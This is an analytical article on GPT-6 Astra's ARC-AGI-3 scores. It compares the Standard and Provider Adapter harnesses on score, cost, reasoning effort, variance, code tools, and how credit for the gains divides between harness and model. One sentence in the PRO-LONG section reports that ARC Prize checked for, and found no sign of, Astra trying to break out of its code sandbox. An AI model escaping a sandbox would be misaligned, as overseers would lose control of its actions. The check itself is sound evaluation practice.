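A harness could instead ask the model to write a readable summary and start the next request from it. Researchers could then see what the model kept and find when an error entered the summary. The same harness would also work with any provider's models. OpenAI's encrypted summaries can only be sent back to OpenAI, but they may suit its models better if the models learned to continue from them.

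A complete log avoids the information loss that comes with compaction. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, has a harness for these games that records the results of moves in a file the agent can consult when it plans. The file can be larger than the context window, but the model needs a tool to search it, which ARC Prize leaves off by default, and has to choose to search. Compaction keeps a condensed history in the context window, so the model sees it without searching.

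### One game under the Provider Adapter

The basic loop is the same as in the Standard harness. Two of its steps change.

| Step | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The game returns a grid | The harness adds it to the history as text | Same |
| 2. The model chooses a move | It reasons in private, then replies | Same |
| 3. The harness passes on the move | The game carries it out | Same |
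| 4. The harness keeps a record of the reply | Visible text only | Visible text and hidden reasoning |
| 5. The history reaches the length limit | The harness drops the oldest messages | The server compacts the history |

Suppose the model is playing a game like s5i5, where clicks change the lengths of coloured bars. On move 10, the grid shows a bar of length 1. The model's hidden reasoning includes a plan to click the control at (59,11) to see what it does, and the observation that if the bar reaches length 3, it will block a corridor needed later. The visible reply contains only the click. The game returns a grid in which the bar has length 2.

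On move 11, a model in the Standard harness receives both grids and the click between them. It can work out that the click lengthened the bar, but it no longer has the warning about the corridor and would have to identify the danger again. The Provider Adapter keeps the model's reasoning from move 10, including the warning, so the model can go straight to the next control without analysing the board from the beginning.

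If the model reasons for 2,000 tokens per move and the threshold is 175,000 tokens, the history crosses the threshold at about move 29. The server condenses it, perhaps into a list of controls, the current position, the warning about the corridor and an unfinished plan. From then on, the model works from this condensed history and the grids and reasoning that follow it.

At the same point, a model in the Standard harness would still have all 29 grids if its notes were short and each move returned one grid. The Provider Adapter can therefore lose exact grids earlier than the Standard harness. In exchange, the model keeps its reasoning from every move until compaction, and a condensed version of that reasoning afterwards. It can still write visible notes, but it no longer depends on them.

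### Training with both features

OpenAI argues that the Standard harness puts its models in a situation they weren't trained for. In training, the models reason privately before they reply or use a tool. The reasoning stays in the history, and if the history grows too long, OpenAI summarises it and the model continues. OpenAI runs its models the same way in ChatGPT and Codex.

This kind of training could teach a model not to repeat its conclusions in the visible reply, since its reasoning will still be there on the next move and short replies save tokens. The same habit is harmful in the Standard harness, where any conclusion left out of the reply is lost. The model's input there also includes a long history of moves with no reasoning attached, which would have been rare or absent in its training.

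Other companies also consider whether a model is used the way it was trained. Fireworks AI, which hosts openly available models, tells customers who train a model with its past reasoning in the history to keep that reasoning there when they run it. According to the documentation for Kimi, a family of models from the Chinese company Moonshot, one of the coding models always preserves its reasoning, and developers must keep that reasoning in the conversation.

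OpenAI's argument is weaker for ordinary conversations with GPT-5.5. As recently as June, when OpenAI was recommending that model, its API discarded reasoning between a user's messages by default, so developers who used GPT-5.5 for such conversations were running it much as ARC Prize did. The argument is stronger for long series of tool calls, where OpenAI already recommended passing the reasoning back, and for GPT-5.6 and later models, which can keep reasoning across turns. It probably applies to Astra, though OpenAI made the argument in July, before Astra's release.

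A model might do worse without its old reasoning because the situation is unlike its training, or because it has lost useful information, which would hurt any player however it was trained. A tester could separate these explanations by having the model write its full reasoning in the visible reply, which the Standard harness carries forward. The model would then have much the same information, but in an unfamiliar place. If it played as well as with the Provider Adapter, the missing information would explain most of the loss. If it still played worse, the mismatch with training would be a better explanation. OpenAI's July post doesn't report such a test.

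### Equivalent features at other providers

Anthropic and Google have their own ways of carrying reasoning forward. Anthropic's interface returns Claude's reasoning in blocks with an encrypted signature, and the developer sends them back unchanged with the rest of the conversation. Since Claude Opus 4.5, these blocks have stayed in the history across turns by default. Anthropic also introduced compaction in early 2026, but its version returns a summary the developer can read. Google's Gemini interface returns encrypted "thought signatures", which the developer also sends back. Google has another interface that, much like OpenAI's, lets the developer continue from an earlier interaction by sending its identifier.

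These features differ between providers. Kimi's interface returns the reasoning as a separate text field, which the developer must include when sending the message back. Providers also differ in how developers control the amount of reasoning. OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, has to support both OpenAI-style effort labels, such as "high", and Anthropic-style token limits. A harness that uses each provider's own features therefore needs different code for each, and the models it tests will not all keep the same information in the same form.

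## What the runs measured

### OpenAI's July experiment

OpenAI tried retained reasoning and compaction on ARC-AGI-3 with GPT-5.6 Sol five weeks before Astra's scores came out. Sol's results had puzzled the company because the model scored only 7.8% on ARC Prize's withheld games, even though it had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics, and beaten the video game Pokémon FireRed.

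OpenAI rebuilt the harness on its Responses API, turned on both features, and had Sol play the 25 public games at max effort. Sol scored 38.3%, up from 13.3% with ARC Prize's harness, and produced about a sixth as many output tokens.

*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reported the same 13.3% score earlier in July. OpenAI may have reused it instead of running the Standard harness again. If so, the experiment compared ARC Prize's software with OpenAI's rewrite of it, and small differences between the two programs could account for some of the 25-point gain.

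OpenAI found that once Sol had access to its earlier reasoning, it reasoned less before each move because it could build on what it had already worked out. It also learned better during a game and followed more coherent strategies. In long runs, compaction helped it keep more of what it had learned.

In OpenAI's demonstration video, Sol finishes all six levels of a game in which no leading model on ARC Prize's leaderboard had got past the first. A player who clears only the first level can score at most 1/21, or 4.8%, on that game, while clearing all six can score 100%. About seven improvements of that size would account for the whole 25-point gain, though OpenAI presumably picked one of its best examples for the video.

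OpenAI added retained reasoning first, then compaction. It reports that compaction raised the score and reduced output tokens, so it seems to have tested retained reasoning alone, but it published no score for that test. It doesn't mention a run with compaction alone. The published results therefore can't show how much each feature contributed.

ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepted this kind of setup. According to The Decoder, he considered general-purpose settings fair if they weren't developed for the benchmark, every API user could turn them on, and testers clearly reported the settings and the cost.

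### ARC Prize's September table

ARC Prize ran Astra on the 55 withheld games in each harness at six levels of reasoning effort. The last column gives the difference between the two harnesses' scores at each effort level.

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter score | Provider Adapter cost | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 | 35.9 |
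| xhigh | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 | 39.1 |
| high | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 | 45.1 |
| medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 | 59.8 |
| low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 | 80.5 |
| none | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 | 61.5 |

The headline scores of 62.7% and 99.9% differ by 37.2 points, but one comes from a run at max effort and the other from a run at high effort. When both runs use the same effort setting, the gap is slightly smaller at max and larger at every other setting.

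### Reasoning effort

In the Standard harness, Astra's score rose from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at max effort. With the Provider Adapter, all six scores were within 3.2 points of each other. Even with effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7%, which TNW points out is 34 points above its best result in the Standard harness.

This makes sense if extra reasoning effort partly makes up for lost memory by letting the model rebuild the rules more thoroughly from old grids and its own notes. The model has much less to rebuild with the Provider Adapter.

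Scores this close to 100% also make any effect of effort hard to detect. One game is worth at most 1.8 points of the total, so the adapter's highest and lowest scores differ by less than two games. Astra fell 3.3 points short of a perfect score with effort set to "none" and 1.4 points short with it set to "max". More effort may therefore have helped with the adapter too, and the benefit might be larger on harder games.

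### Cost

The Provider Adapter run scored higher and cost less than the Standard run at every effort setting. It was 34% cheaper at max effort and 60% cheaper at medium. The six Standard runs cost $240,167 in total, and the six adapter runs cost $118,336.

More effort also tended to make a run cheaper. With the adapter, the cost fell at each step from none to max. In the Standard harness, it fell at each step from medium to max, and the run with no reasoning was the most expensive.

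The prices of input and output help explain this. TNW reports that Astra costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. If Astra reads grids at about one token per character, as OpenAI reported for its models in July, a full window in the Standard harness costs up to

175,000 × $10 / 1,000,000 = $1.75

per move before the model has written anything. That is as much as 35,000 tokens of output. A model that thinks for longer but makes fewer moves can therefore save money.

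Failing a level can take far more moves than winning it. If the human baseline for a level is 20 moves, an agent that understands the level might finish in 10, while a stuck agent can continue until the cut-off at 100. At $1.75 per move, the level costs $17.50 for the first agent and $175 for the second. The adapter should also get more of the discount for repeated input.

Getting stuck early can also make a run cheaper, because the agent never reaches the later levels. This may be why the Standard run at low effort, which had the lowest score in the table, cost less than the runs at none and medium. ARC Prize's post doesn't break the costs down by move or by game.

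People were much cheaper, at about $12.78 per attempted game before bonuses, by ARC Prize's estimate. Astra's 99.9% run cost $342 per game.

### Why no reasoning beat low reasoning

In the Standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% with effort set to none and 17.5% with it set to low. This may be because a model without hidden reasoning does its thinking in the visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps for the next move. At low effort, the model may instead do a little hidden reasoning, which the harness discards, and reply with little more than an action.

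Earlier OpenAI models' behavior fits this explanation. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a thread from 1 June, reported that GPT and Gemini models, unlike others, didn't "think out loud" in their replies and returned only an action. ARC Prize therefore added the explicit invitation to carry notes forward and said it would use the new prompt from then on, so Astra's September runs almost certainly used it. But a model that can reason in private might still leave most of its thinking out of its replies, even when invited to take notes.

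Astra's score dropped at low effort only in the harness that discards hidden reasoning. With the adapter, it scored 98.0% at low effort and 96.7% with effort set to none. If low effort simply made Astra hasty, its score should have dropped with the adapter too.

A researcher could test the explanation by comparing recordings of the same games at both settings, measuring how much Astra wrote in each visible reply and how often it stated a rule or a plan. If the explanation is right, the replies with effort set to "none" should be longer and contain more rules and plans. Astra should also reuse those rules on later moves, while at low effort it should more often repeat experiments whose results it had already seen.

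ARC Prize has done similar work before: it analyzed 160 replays and reasoning traces from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, and published the package it used. According to its documentation, the harness trims long outputs and reasoning to keep the data it sends to the server with each action within 16 KB, so the longest replies, which matter most here, could be incomplete in the public replays. The tester's local recordings contain the full replies.

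Even complete recordings would show only that longer replies and better play went together. To test whether the replies caused the better play, a tester could rerun the games with reasoning effort set to none, but delete everything except the action from each reply before the next move. If keeping that text was what helped, the score should fall sharply. The tester could also run the games at low effort and require Astra to write out its full reasoning in the visible reply, which should raise the score.

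### Speed and tokens

ARC Prize also compared speed and token use on the 167 pairs of game and effort setting that Astra solved in both harnesses, pooling the public and withheld games and all six effort settings. On those pairs, the adapter runs were about 3.66 times faster in total and used 49% fewer tokens.

The time fell by more than the token count, probably because the count includes input. A model reads input much faster than it writes output, so a large cut in hidden reasoning can save a lot of time while reducing the total token count by less. Sol's sixfold drop in output tokens in July fits this, though it can't be compared directly with the 49% because it excludes input.

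If ARC Prize ran all 80 games at all six settings, there would be 480 pairs, and the 167 pairs would be 35% of them. Astra solved nearly everything with the adapter, so most of the missing pairs must be games it failed to finish in the Standard harness. This suggests that it lost most of its points there on unfinished games, not on slow wins.

Comparing only games that both setups solved favours games that suit the Standard harness. It probably also gives more weight to the higher effort settings, where Astra solved more games without the adapter. This could understate the savings by leaving out games in which a stuck model kept playing until the cut-off, or overstate them by leaving out the failed games that ended early at little cost.

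The costs in the table cover every withheld game, won or lost, so they don't have this problem. Over all six settings, the adapter runs cost 51% less. This suggests that the token savings weren't limited to the 167 pairs, although cost doesn't track token use exactly because different tokens have different prices.

The comparison also uses the total time across all games, so a few very long ones could greatly affect the 3.66. That total would include any delays on OpenAI's servers.

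### Actions compared with people

With the Provider Adapter at max effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of the levels it completed. On average, it used 51.7% fewer actions per level than the baseline.

Much of this efficiency didn't affect the score, because Astra was well past the cap on a typical level. Its many bonuses could offset a few slow levels, so the 1.4 points it lost at max effort probably came mainly from levels it didn't finish. Missing the last three levels of a single six-level game would lower the score by 1.3 points.

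Before the launch, ARC Prize expected people to stay ahead on this measure, thinking that an AI able to solve a game might still need many more actions to explore it. It found instead that the best models tended either to miss how a game worked or, once they understood it, to play about as efficiently as people.

The comparison favours Astra in some ways. Thinking doesn't count as an action, so Astra could analyse a grid at length before each move, while the human testers had at most 30 minutes per game. The testers earned their bonus for solving the game, not for using fewer actions, so they had little reason to avoid a few extra ones. The baseline is also the median player's action count, so Astra could beat it without beating the best player.

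However, the baseline leaves out everyone who failed the level. ARC Prize's post gives no equivalent figures for the Standard harness, so we can't tell whether Astra was equally efficient on the levels it completed there.

### How much the scores could vary

Each score comes from a single run. ARC Prize's testing policy rules out averaging over several runs, and the table has no error bars. A model can make different moves when it replays a game, so another run would probably give a somewhat different score.

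It is still possible to work out an upper limit on this variation. Suppose luck in one game doesn't affect the others. If the expected score is p, written as a fraction, the standard deviation (the usual measure of how far repeated runs would scatter) can be no larger than

√(p(1 − p) / 55)

For a score of 62.7%, the formula gives 6.5 points. The real figure is probably smaller, because a model will almost always win certain games and lose certain others. The formula would fail if one fault, such as a server problem, affected many games at once.

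| Comparison | Difference (points) | Largest likely standard deviation of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Astra at max: Provider Adapter against Standard | 35.9 | 6.7 |
| Astra in Standard: none against low | 17.7 | 8.2 |
| Astra in Standard: max against xhigh | 3.4 | 9.3 |
| Astra with Provider Adapter: high against max | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Sol on the 25 public games, July | 25.0 | 11.9 |

The gap between the harnesses at max effort is more than five times the largest likely standard deviation, and the adapter also scored higher at the other five effort settings, so chance can't plausibly explain it. The differences between none and low effort and between Sol's two scores are each a little over twice that standard deviation, so they are probably real, but repeat runs would help check them. The small differences between neighbouring effort settings could easily be luck.

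The 99.9% is also the best of six results. The highest of several scores tends to be a lucky one, and there is no good evidence that high effort works better than max with the adapter. The average of the six adapter scores, 98.3%, is probably a better estimate of what another run would score. TNW reports that OpenAI's draft announcement gave 98.6%, which matches the adapter score at max, while the live version gave 99.99%. ARC Prize's results page lists 99.95%.

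According to TNW, Chollet gave the Standard figure as 66% in a post, while ARC Prize's table lists 62.7%. TNW doesn't explain the difference.

The newer GPT-6.2 Astra showed a similar gap, scoring 70.3% in the Standard harness and 100% with the adapter, according to Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*.

### What the run without reasoning adds

ARC Prize switched on retained reasoning and compaction together, as OpenAI had in its final July setup, so most of the table doesn't show their separate effects. In the row for no reasoning, the adapter raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7%. If "none" turns off hidden reasoning completely, there was no reasoning to retain, so retained reasoning can't explain that gain.

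At this setting, the 61.5-point gain must come from another difference between the harnesses, most likely how they handle a long history. The adapter condenses old material instead of dropping it, and may let the history grow much longer first. If Astra was thinking in its visible replies, rolling truncation in the Standard harness was removing that thinking.

Retained reasoning may still contribute substantially at higher settings, where much of the model's reasoning is hidden. To separate the two features' effects at those settings, ARC Prize would need to test each feature without the other, using the same length limit in every run.

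### The $10,000 limit

ARC Prize's policy limits each run on the withheld games to $10,000. All twelve Astra runs cost more than this, and the cheapest was $17,332. According to its notes, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* also shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. ARC Prize's post on Astra doesn't explain the exception.

In June, after a run of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 went over $10,000, ARC Prize announced that it would introduce a hard cap on the cost of each game. It didn't say in its post on Astra whether a cap applied in September. If one did, it would have stopped more games in the Standard runs, which were more expensive, and this would explain part of the gap in scores between the harnesses.

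## Code tools and harnesses built for the benchmark

Neither of the harnesses behind Astra's two scores let it run code, so code execution doesn't explain the rise from 62.7% to 99.9%. Readers of TNW's account of the scores could easily think otherwise, because it defines a harness as the software that sets a model's tools, memory and context, with tools listed first.

A code tool lets a model write a program, have the harness run it, and see the output. This is a big advantage in ARC-AGI-3, because running a program doesn't count as an action. Once a model has worked out the rules of a game, it can write them into a simulator, try thousands of sequences of moves there, and play only the shortest one that wins.

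### No code tools in either scored run

The testing policy requires ARC Prize to declare any tools it switches on. ARC Prize declared none for either harness in its post on Astra, and neither retained reasoning nor compaction lets a model run code. In July, OpenAI also described the official harness as having no tools.

Code tools therefore explain none of the 37-point gap. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper points out, however, that a model could be using tools inside its provider's service, where ARC Prize can't see them. There is no sign that OpenAI did this with Astra, and hidden tools would distort the comparison only if they helped more in one harness than in the other.

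### Astra with a code sandbox

ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, whose developers had helped ARC Prize look for weaknesses in the benchmark early on. PRO-LONG gave Astra a sandbox, an isolated environment for writing and running programs. ARC Prize saw no evidence that Astra tried to break out of the sandbox.

Astra wrote new tools for each game, including programs that read the grid, simulated the rules and searched for a plan. In tu93, a maze with guards and moving patrols, it began with `maze_solver.py` to find its way around. It then added `combat_solver.py` for the rules of fighting and `patrol_solver.py` for the patrols' movements. A fourth program, `sync_state.py`, compared Astra's predictions with what happened in the game. A simulator with a wrong rule will eventually predict the wrong grid, so this comparison can expose errors that are hard to check for in written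 notes.

ARC Prize treats this run as a measure of the model and its tools together, because the human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad. That argument is stronger for the interpreter than for the scratch pad. Astra's visible notes in the Standard harness are already a kind of scratch pad, and they mostly make up for memory that human testers already have. But no tester had anything like a program that can search thousands of move sequences. ARC Prize's post gives no score for the PRO-LONG run, so it doesn't show how much code would have added to either official result.

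### PRO-LONG's log

*PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple harness that adds an entry to a text file after every action. Each entry contains the action number, level, attempt, score, the model's short plan, the action and the resulting grid. The harness never deletes or summarises anything in the file. The model can open parts of the file, search it for a pattern, or analyse it with a Python script. For example, the model might find every point where the score rose and look at the moves just before.

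The model needs to search the file because the file soon outgrows its context window. Most of the tests limited a game to 500 actions. Each grid takes about 4,096 tokens, so a game of that length produces at least 2 million tokens, but the agent could have only about 250,000 in context at once.

Fox and colleagues compared this setup with the same coding agent without the log. This second version received the current grid with each request, had the same tools, and could save its own notes and programs. On the 25 public games, the log raised scores by an average of 18.0 points across GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and Fable 5. Both versions could run code, so the gain came from the complete record.

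They also gave GPT-5.5 the log but took away some of its tools:

| Tools available to GPT-5.5 | With the log | Without the log |
|---|---|---|
| Reading files | 23.1% | – |
| Reading and text search | 27.2% | – |
| Reading, text search and Python | 38.3% | – |
| All of these, plus writing and editing files | 41.2% | 24.0% |

The tools for writing and editing files, which an agent would normally use for notes, added only 2.9 points. In another test, the researchers wiped the agent's own files after every call. Its score fell from 41.2% to 40.7% with the log, and from 24.0% to 19.9% without it. Notes seem to help mainly when the agent has no better record. GPT-5.5 spent 59% of its tool calls managing its files without the log, and 19% with it.

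GPT-5.5 needed both the log and the tools to reach 41.2%. It scored 23.1% with the log but no way to search or analyse it, and 24.0% with every tool but no log. Python alone added 11.1 points. It lets the model find things in the log, which is part of remembering, and also simulate the game and calculate a route. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two uses.

In the game m0r0, the player steers two blocks through a maze at once. With the log, GPT-5.5 wrote the movement rules as a program and used it to search for routes of more than 50 moves. It scored 100% in all five runs, compared with an average of 34.2% without the log. In sb26 and cd82, where the current grid shows most of what a player needs to know, GPT-5.5 did well with or without the log.

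Fox and colleagues also lowered the limit at which the agent compacts its conversation, from 244,000 tokens to 64,000. As the limit shrank, the agent's score dropped steadily without the log but did not fall with it. The Provider Adapter also lacks a complete log, so a weaker model than Astra might lose points using it when the service condenses the model's history.

### Schema's executable world models

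Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, go further and have the model write its theory of each game as a program. Given a grid and an action, the program must predict the next grid. The harness puts these predictions to use in three ways:

1. It replays every recorded move through the program and lists the wrong predictions, so the model can correct its theory.
2. It searches within the program for a sequence of moves that reaches a goal the model has chosen. This uses no actions in the real game.
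3. It plays the chosen sequence one move at a time and stops as soon as a prediction is wrong.

Fable 5 scored 99.2% on the public games with Schema and finished every game in fewer actions than the human baseline. It scored 58.7% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can also run programs and keep files.

To find out which parts mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time and had Opus 4.8 play the ten public games with the highest human action counts:

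| Version of Schema | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
| No check against past moves | 62.3% |
| No search for plans | 59.2% |
| Theory in prose instead of code | 58.8% |
| No stop after a wrong prediction | 52.4% |

Removing the stop did the most damage. In ls20, the agent assumed it could reuse refuelling stations. Without the stop, it carried on for 42 actions after its first wrong prediction, returned to an empty station and ran out of energy. A longer memory or a code interpreter might not have prevented this, because the agent also had to notice that its theory had failed.

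A model may not need a special harness to work this way, though. PRO-LONG's instructions don't ask for a simulator, but models using it sometimes wrote one. Fox and colleagues measured 82.1% for PRO-LONG and 84.4% for Schema, with a limit of 500 actions and counting the better of two attempts at each game. PRO-LONG used less than a quarter as many tokens as Schema, weighted by price.

### How much code adds to memory

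Several teams have now tested GPT-5.6 Sol at max effort on the same 25 public games, which allows a rough comparison of memory and tools:

| Setup | Memory | Code tools | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard harness | Visible notes and recent grids | No | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's July harness | Retained reasoning and compaction | No | 38.3% |
| Codex | Retained reasoning, compaction and files | Yes | 62.3% |
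| Schema | Complete history and a program of the rules | Yes, with checking and planning | 96.7% |

The Codex and Schema results come from Zeng and colleagues. Codex has the same two memory features as OpenAI's July harness, so the 24 points between the second and third rows probably come largely from code and files. Sol gained about as much from these as from the two memory features. The experiments may have differed in other ways, such as instructions and action limits, so the individual steps are approximate. But they show why it matters that neither of Astra's official runs had tools. If ARC Prize had allowed code in only one of them, code could have explained much of the gap.

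*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) also found a large benefit from tools. It compared a harness that could improve only its memory with one that could also improve its skills and tools. On the public games, the second harness raised Opus 4.8's score from 59.3% to 77.5% and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 25.9% to 38.2%.

An agent can also use code as memory by saving it. *Continual Harness* (Karten, 2026) compared two harnesses that let Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro run programs. One, also called Continual Harness, had the model save useful routines and regularly revise them, and 62% of its actions came from saved routines. The other, Hermes, also allowed the model to save routines, but the model rarely did and kept rewriting similar programs from scratch. Continual Harness scored 20.54% and Hermes 8.25%. Hermes completed slightly more levels, 70 against 64, but took about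 15 times as many actions as humans on them, compared with about 1.5 times for Continual Harness. The harnesses also differ in other ways, including when they give up on a game, so the saved routines may not explain the whole difference.

Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 without these tools, so they had almost no room to improve its score there, but they can still help it elsewhere. Zeng and colleagues also tested Astra on DiG-bench, a set of text games with hidden rules. At medium effort, it won 11 of the 21 public games in a basic harness and 19 with Schema. At max effort, it won 19 in the basic harness and all 21 with Schema.

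### Strands and NVIDIA with Claude Opus 5

Two companies reached nearly perfect public scores with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Strands Agents reports completing every level and scoring 99.95%. Its harness borrows PRO-LONG's log and gives the model tools for searching files and running programs. Opus 5 wrote 734 scripts over the 25 games, or about 29 per game.

Strands's published code creates a new agent each time the game needs another batch of moves. The new agent receives the log and any files left by earlier agents, but not the previous agent's conversation or hidden reasoning. Opus 5 could therefore play almost perfectly without retaining its reasoning between batches, as long as it had a complete record and the tools to use it. In its 99.9% run, by contrast, Astra retained its reasoning but had no searchable log and no code.

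NVIDIA reports a score of 100% with AVO (Agentic Variation Operators), an agent it first used to speed up GPU kernels, the small programs that run on graphics chips. In one such project, AVO tried more than 500 approaches over seven days. It keeps a lasting memory of its results and reasoning, and a supervisor steps in when the main agent gets stuck or repeats itself. For ARC-AGI-3, NVIDIA connected AVO to the games and gave it the grids as text. It completed all 183 public levels in 6,624 actions, about 12% fewer than Han and colleagues' VISTA harness needed with the same model. NVIDIA didn't test how much the memory or the supervisor contributed.

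| Harness | Model | Public score | What lasts between calls | Requires a simulator? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRO-LONG | Fable 5 | 94.6% | Complete log and the agent's files | No |
| Schema | Fable 5 | 99.2% | Complete history and a program of the rules | Yes |
| Strands | Opus 5 | 99.95% | Complete log and the agent's files | No |
| AVO | Opus 5 | 100% | Stored results and reasoning | No |

The PRO-LONG score comes from a run limited to 2,000 actions per game. All four harnesses preserve far more information than the Standard harness, but they also differ from it in their tools and instructions, so their scores don't isolate the effect of memory.

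Strands and NVIDIA both mention Opus 5's official score, which ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) lists as 30.16% at high effort. Strands treats the difference of almost 70 points as a sign of how much ability goes unused without a harness. NVIDIA warns against using the difference to measure what AVO contributed, since the reasoning setting and the rest of the test setup also changed. The official score also comes from the withheld games, not the public ones.

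### General-purpose and tailored harnesses

Developers can also raise a harness's score by building knowledge of the games into it. ARC Prize published an extreme example, a program that replays human players' moves. It scores 100% on every public game but would be useless on a new one.

ARC Prize looked for a subtler version of this problem before the launch. It hired researchers to build general harnesses aimed at three public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33, then tested the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers hadn't been able to use. On a variant of the game tr87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. On bp35, it scored 0% with or without the harness. Fox and colleagues also work at Duke, so that harness may have been an early version of PRO-LONG.

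ARC Prize drew two conclusions from the test. The first was that Opus could read the grids and play through the existing interface, since it did so in tr87 once it had a suitable harness. The 97.1% supports this. The second was that success on games a harness's builders have seen doesn't carry over to games they haven't. The two examples support this less well, because neither game was among the three the researchers were targeting. They do show that the same harness can greatly improve a model's play in one unfamiliar game and not help at all in another.

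The 0% on bp35 also depended partly on the model, since Fable 5 cleared the game with Schema and Opus 5 cleared it with the Strands and NVIDIA harnesses.

Lehmann and Vahdati provide better evidence on tailoring. They had models write their own harnesses, use them to play five development games, and revise the code twice. This produced 27 series of harnesses, with scores ranging from zero to nearly perfect. Scores improved more on the development games than on games held back for testing, so even a harness that contains no stored solutions can be overfitted to the games used to develop it.

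Most of the harnesses in the table above combine general methods with some preparation for these games. For example, PRO-LONG's instructions tell the model that a rising score means it has cleared a level and that most games have a step limit or timer. They also suggest dividing the grid into connected shapes and working out which might be the player, walls or goals. The Standard harness includes no such advice. PRO-LONG's log, however, isn't specific to ARC-AGI-3. Fox and colleagues also tried it on NetHack, a long dungeon game, which the agent played five times in a row with access to the log of its earlier attempts. GPT-5.6's average best result rose from 13.5% to 24.5%.

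The Provider Adapter is much less tailored to the benchmark than any of these, because its two features are general-purpose and contain no advice about games. This fits ARC Prize's rule that official scores should come from systems that weren't specially prepared for the benchmark.

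## How much of the gap belongs to the harness and how much to the model

TNW's headline on the 99.9% was that the number "came from a harness, not the model". The argument for this has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Both runs used the same weights, the numbers inside a model that training sets.
2. The software around the model was different.
3. The scores were different, 62.7% and 99.9%.
4. Therefore the software produced the 99.9%.

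The premises are true, and the difference in reasoning effort between the runs hardly matters. But the premises support only the narrower conclusion that changing the software caused the 37-point difference in scores. Both runs used Astra's weights, so comparing the runs can't show how much the weights contributed to either score.

TNW's reasoning also supports the opposite conclusion. GPT-5.6 Sol had the two features behind Astra's 99.9%, retained reasoning and compaction, but scored 38.3% on the public games. Its weights were different, so by the same logic the model produced Astra's 99.9%. The two arguments have the same form but contradict each other, so neither proves its conclusion.

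The Standard harness contributes to the 62.7% score by supplying dozens of past grids and carrying the model's notes forward, so the model can't be credited with all 62.7 points and the harness with only the other 37.2. With a cruder harness that sent only the current grid, the same model would probably score lower, and the gap would be wider. There is no score for the model alone, because it can't play without a harness.

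TNW's article is more careful than its headline. It describes the jump from GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7% as enormous, and as the like-for-like comparison. Both scores come from the Standard harness, so that jump is due to the model.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra with and without the features

| | Standard harness | Retained reasoning and compaction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (public games) |
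| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The 38.3% comes from OpenAI's own run on the 25 public games. The other three scores are ARC Prize's, on the 55 withheld games. Suppose for a moment that all four were comparable. Going from Sol in the Standard harness to Astra with the features then adds 92.1 points, and the harness's share depends on which change comes first:

| Order of the changes | Gain from the harness | Gain from the model | Harness's share |
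|---|---|---|---|
| Model first, then harness | 37.2 points | 54.9 points | 40% |
| Harness first, then model | 30.5 points | 61.6 points | 33% |

The shares differ because the features add 30.5 points to Sol's score but 37.2 to Astra's. The extra 6.7 points, which statisticians call an *interaction*, appear only when both changes are made:

99.9 − 62.7 − 38.3 + 7.8 = 6.7

The data give no basis for assigning those points to the harness or to the model. One convention, the Shapley value from game theory, averages over the possible orders and would give the harness 37% of the total. That is a reasonable way to divide credit, but choosing it is a judgment about fairness.

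The four scores aren't fully comparable, though. In the Standard harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the withheld ones, so with the features it would probably also have scored less on the withheld games than the 38.3% it scored on the public ones. It would have scored 32.8% if the features had added the same 25 points, or 22.5% if they had multiplied its score by the same factor of 2.9.

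| Sol's assumed score with the features | Harness's share, harness first | Harness's share, model first |
|---|---|---|
| 38.3% | 33% | 40% |
| 32.8% | 27% | 40% |
| 22.5% | 16% | 40% |

The harness's share is between 16% and 40% in all of these cases, so most of the gap between Sol and Astra comes from the change of model. Using Astra's 98.6% at max effort instead of the 99.9% changes the shares by less than a percentage point.

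These shares apply to the gap between Astra and Sol. Between Astra's own two runs, only the harness changed (apart from the effort setting), so the harness accounts for the whole difference. Someone who credits the harness with only a third of the gap may also be right, if they are comparing Astra with Sol.

The 6.7 points could also be due to chance. The formula used earlier for the largest likely variation gives a standard deviation of up to 12 points for this combination of four scores. The results for Sol and Astra alone therefore don't show that the features help a stronger model more.

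### Other models in both harnesses

Comparing the two harnesses on more models would better show how much of the gap comes from the harness. ARC Prize said in September that it would report scores for both harnesses from then on, but its results page lists one ARC-AGI-3 score per model, without the harness used.

We can work out from other reports which harness produced several of the scores on the results page. For GPT-6 Astra, the page lists the Provider Adapter score. Faisal's report on the results that ARC Prize released on 4 December gives scores in both harnesses for GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and the page lists the adapter score for both. Faisal also reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the Standard harness with 81.2%, so any higher score must have come from the adapter, including Fable 5.2's own 97.72% and GPT-6.1 Sol's 96.37%.

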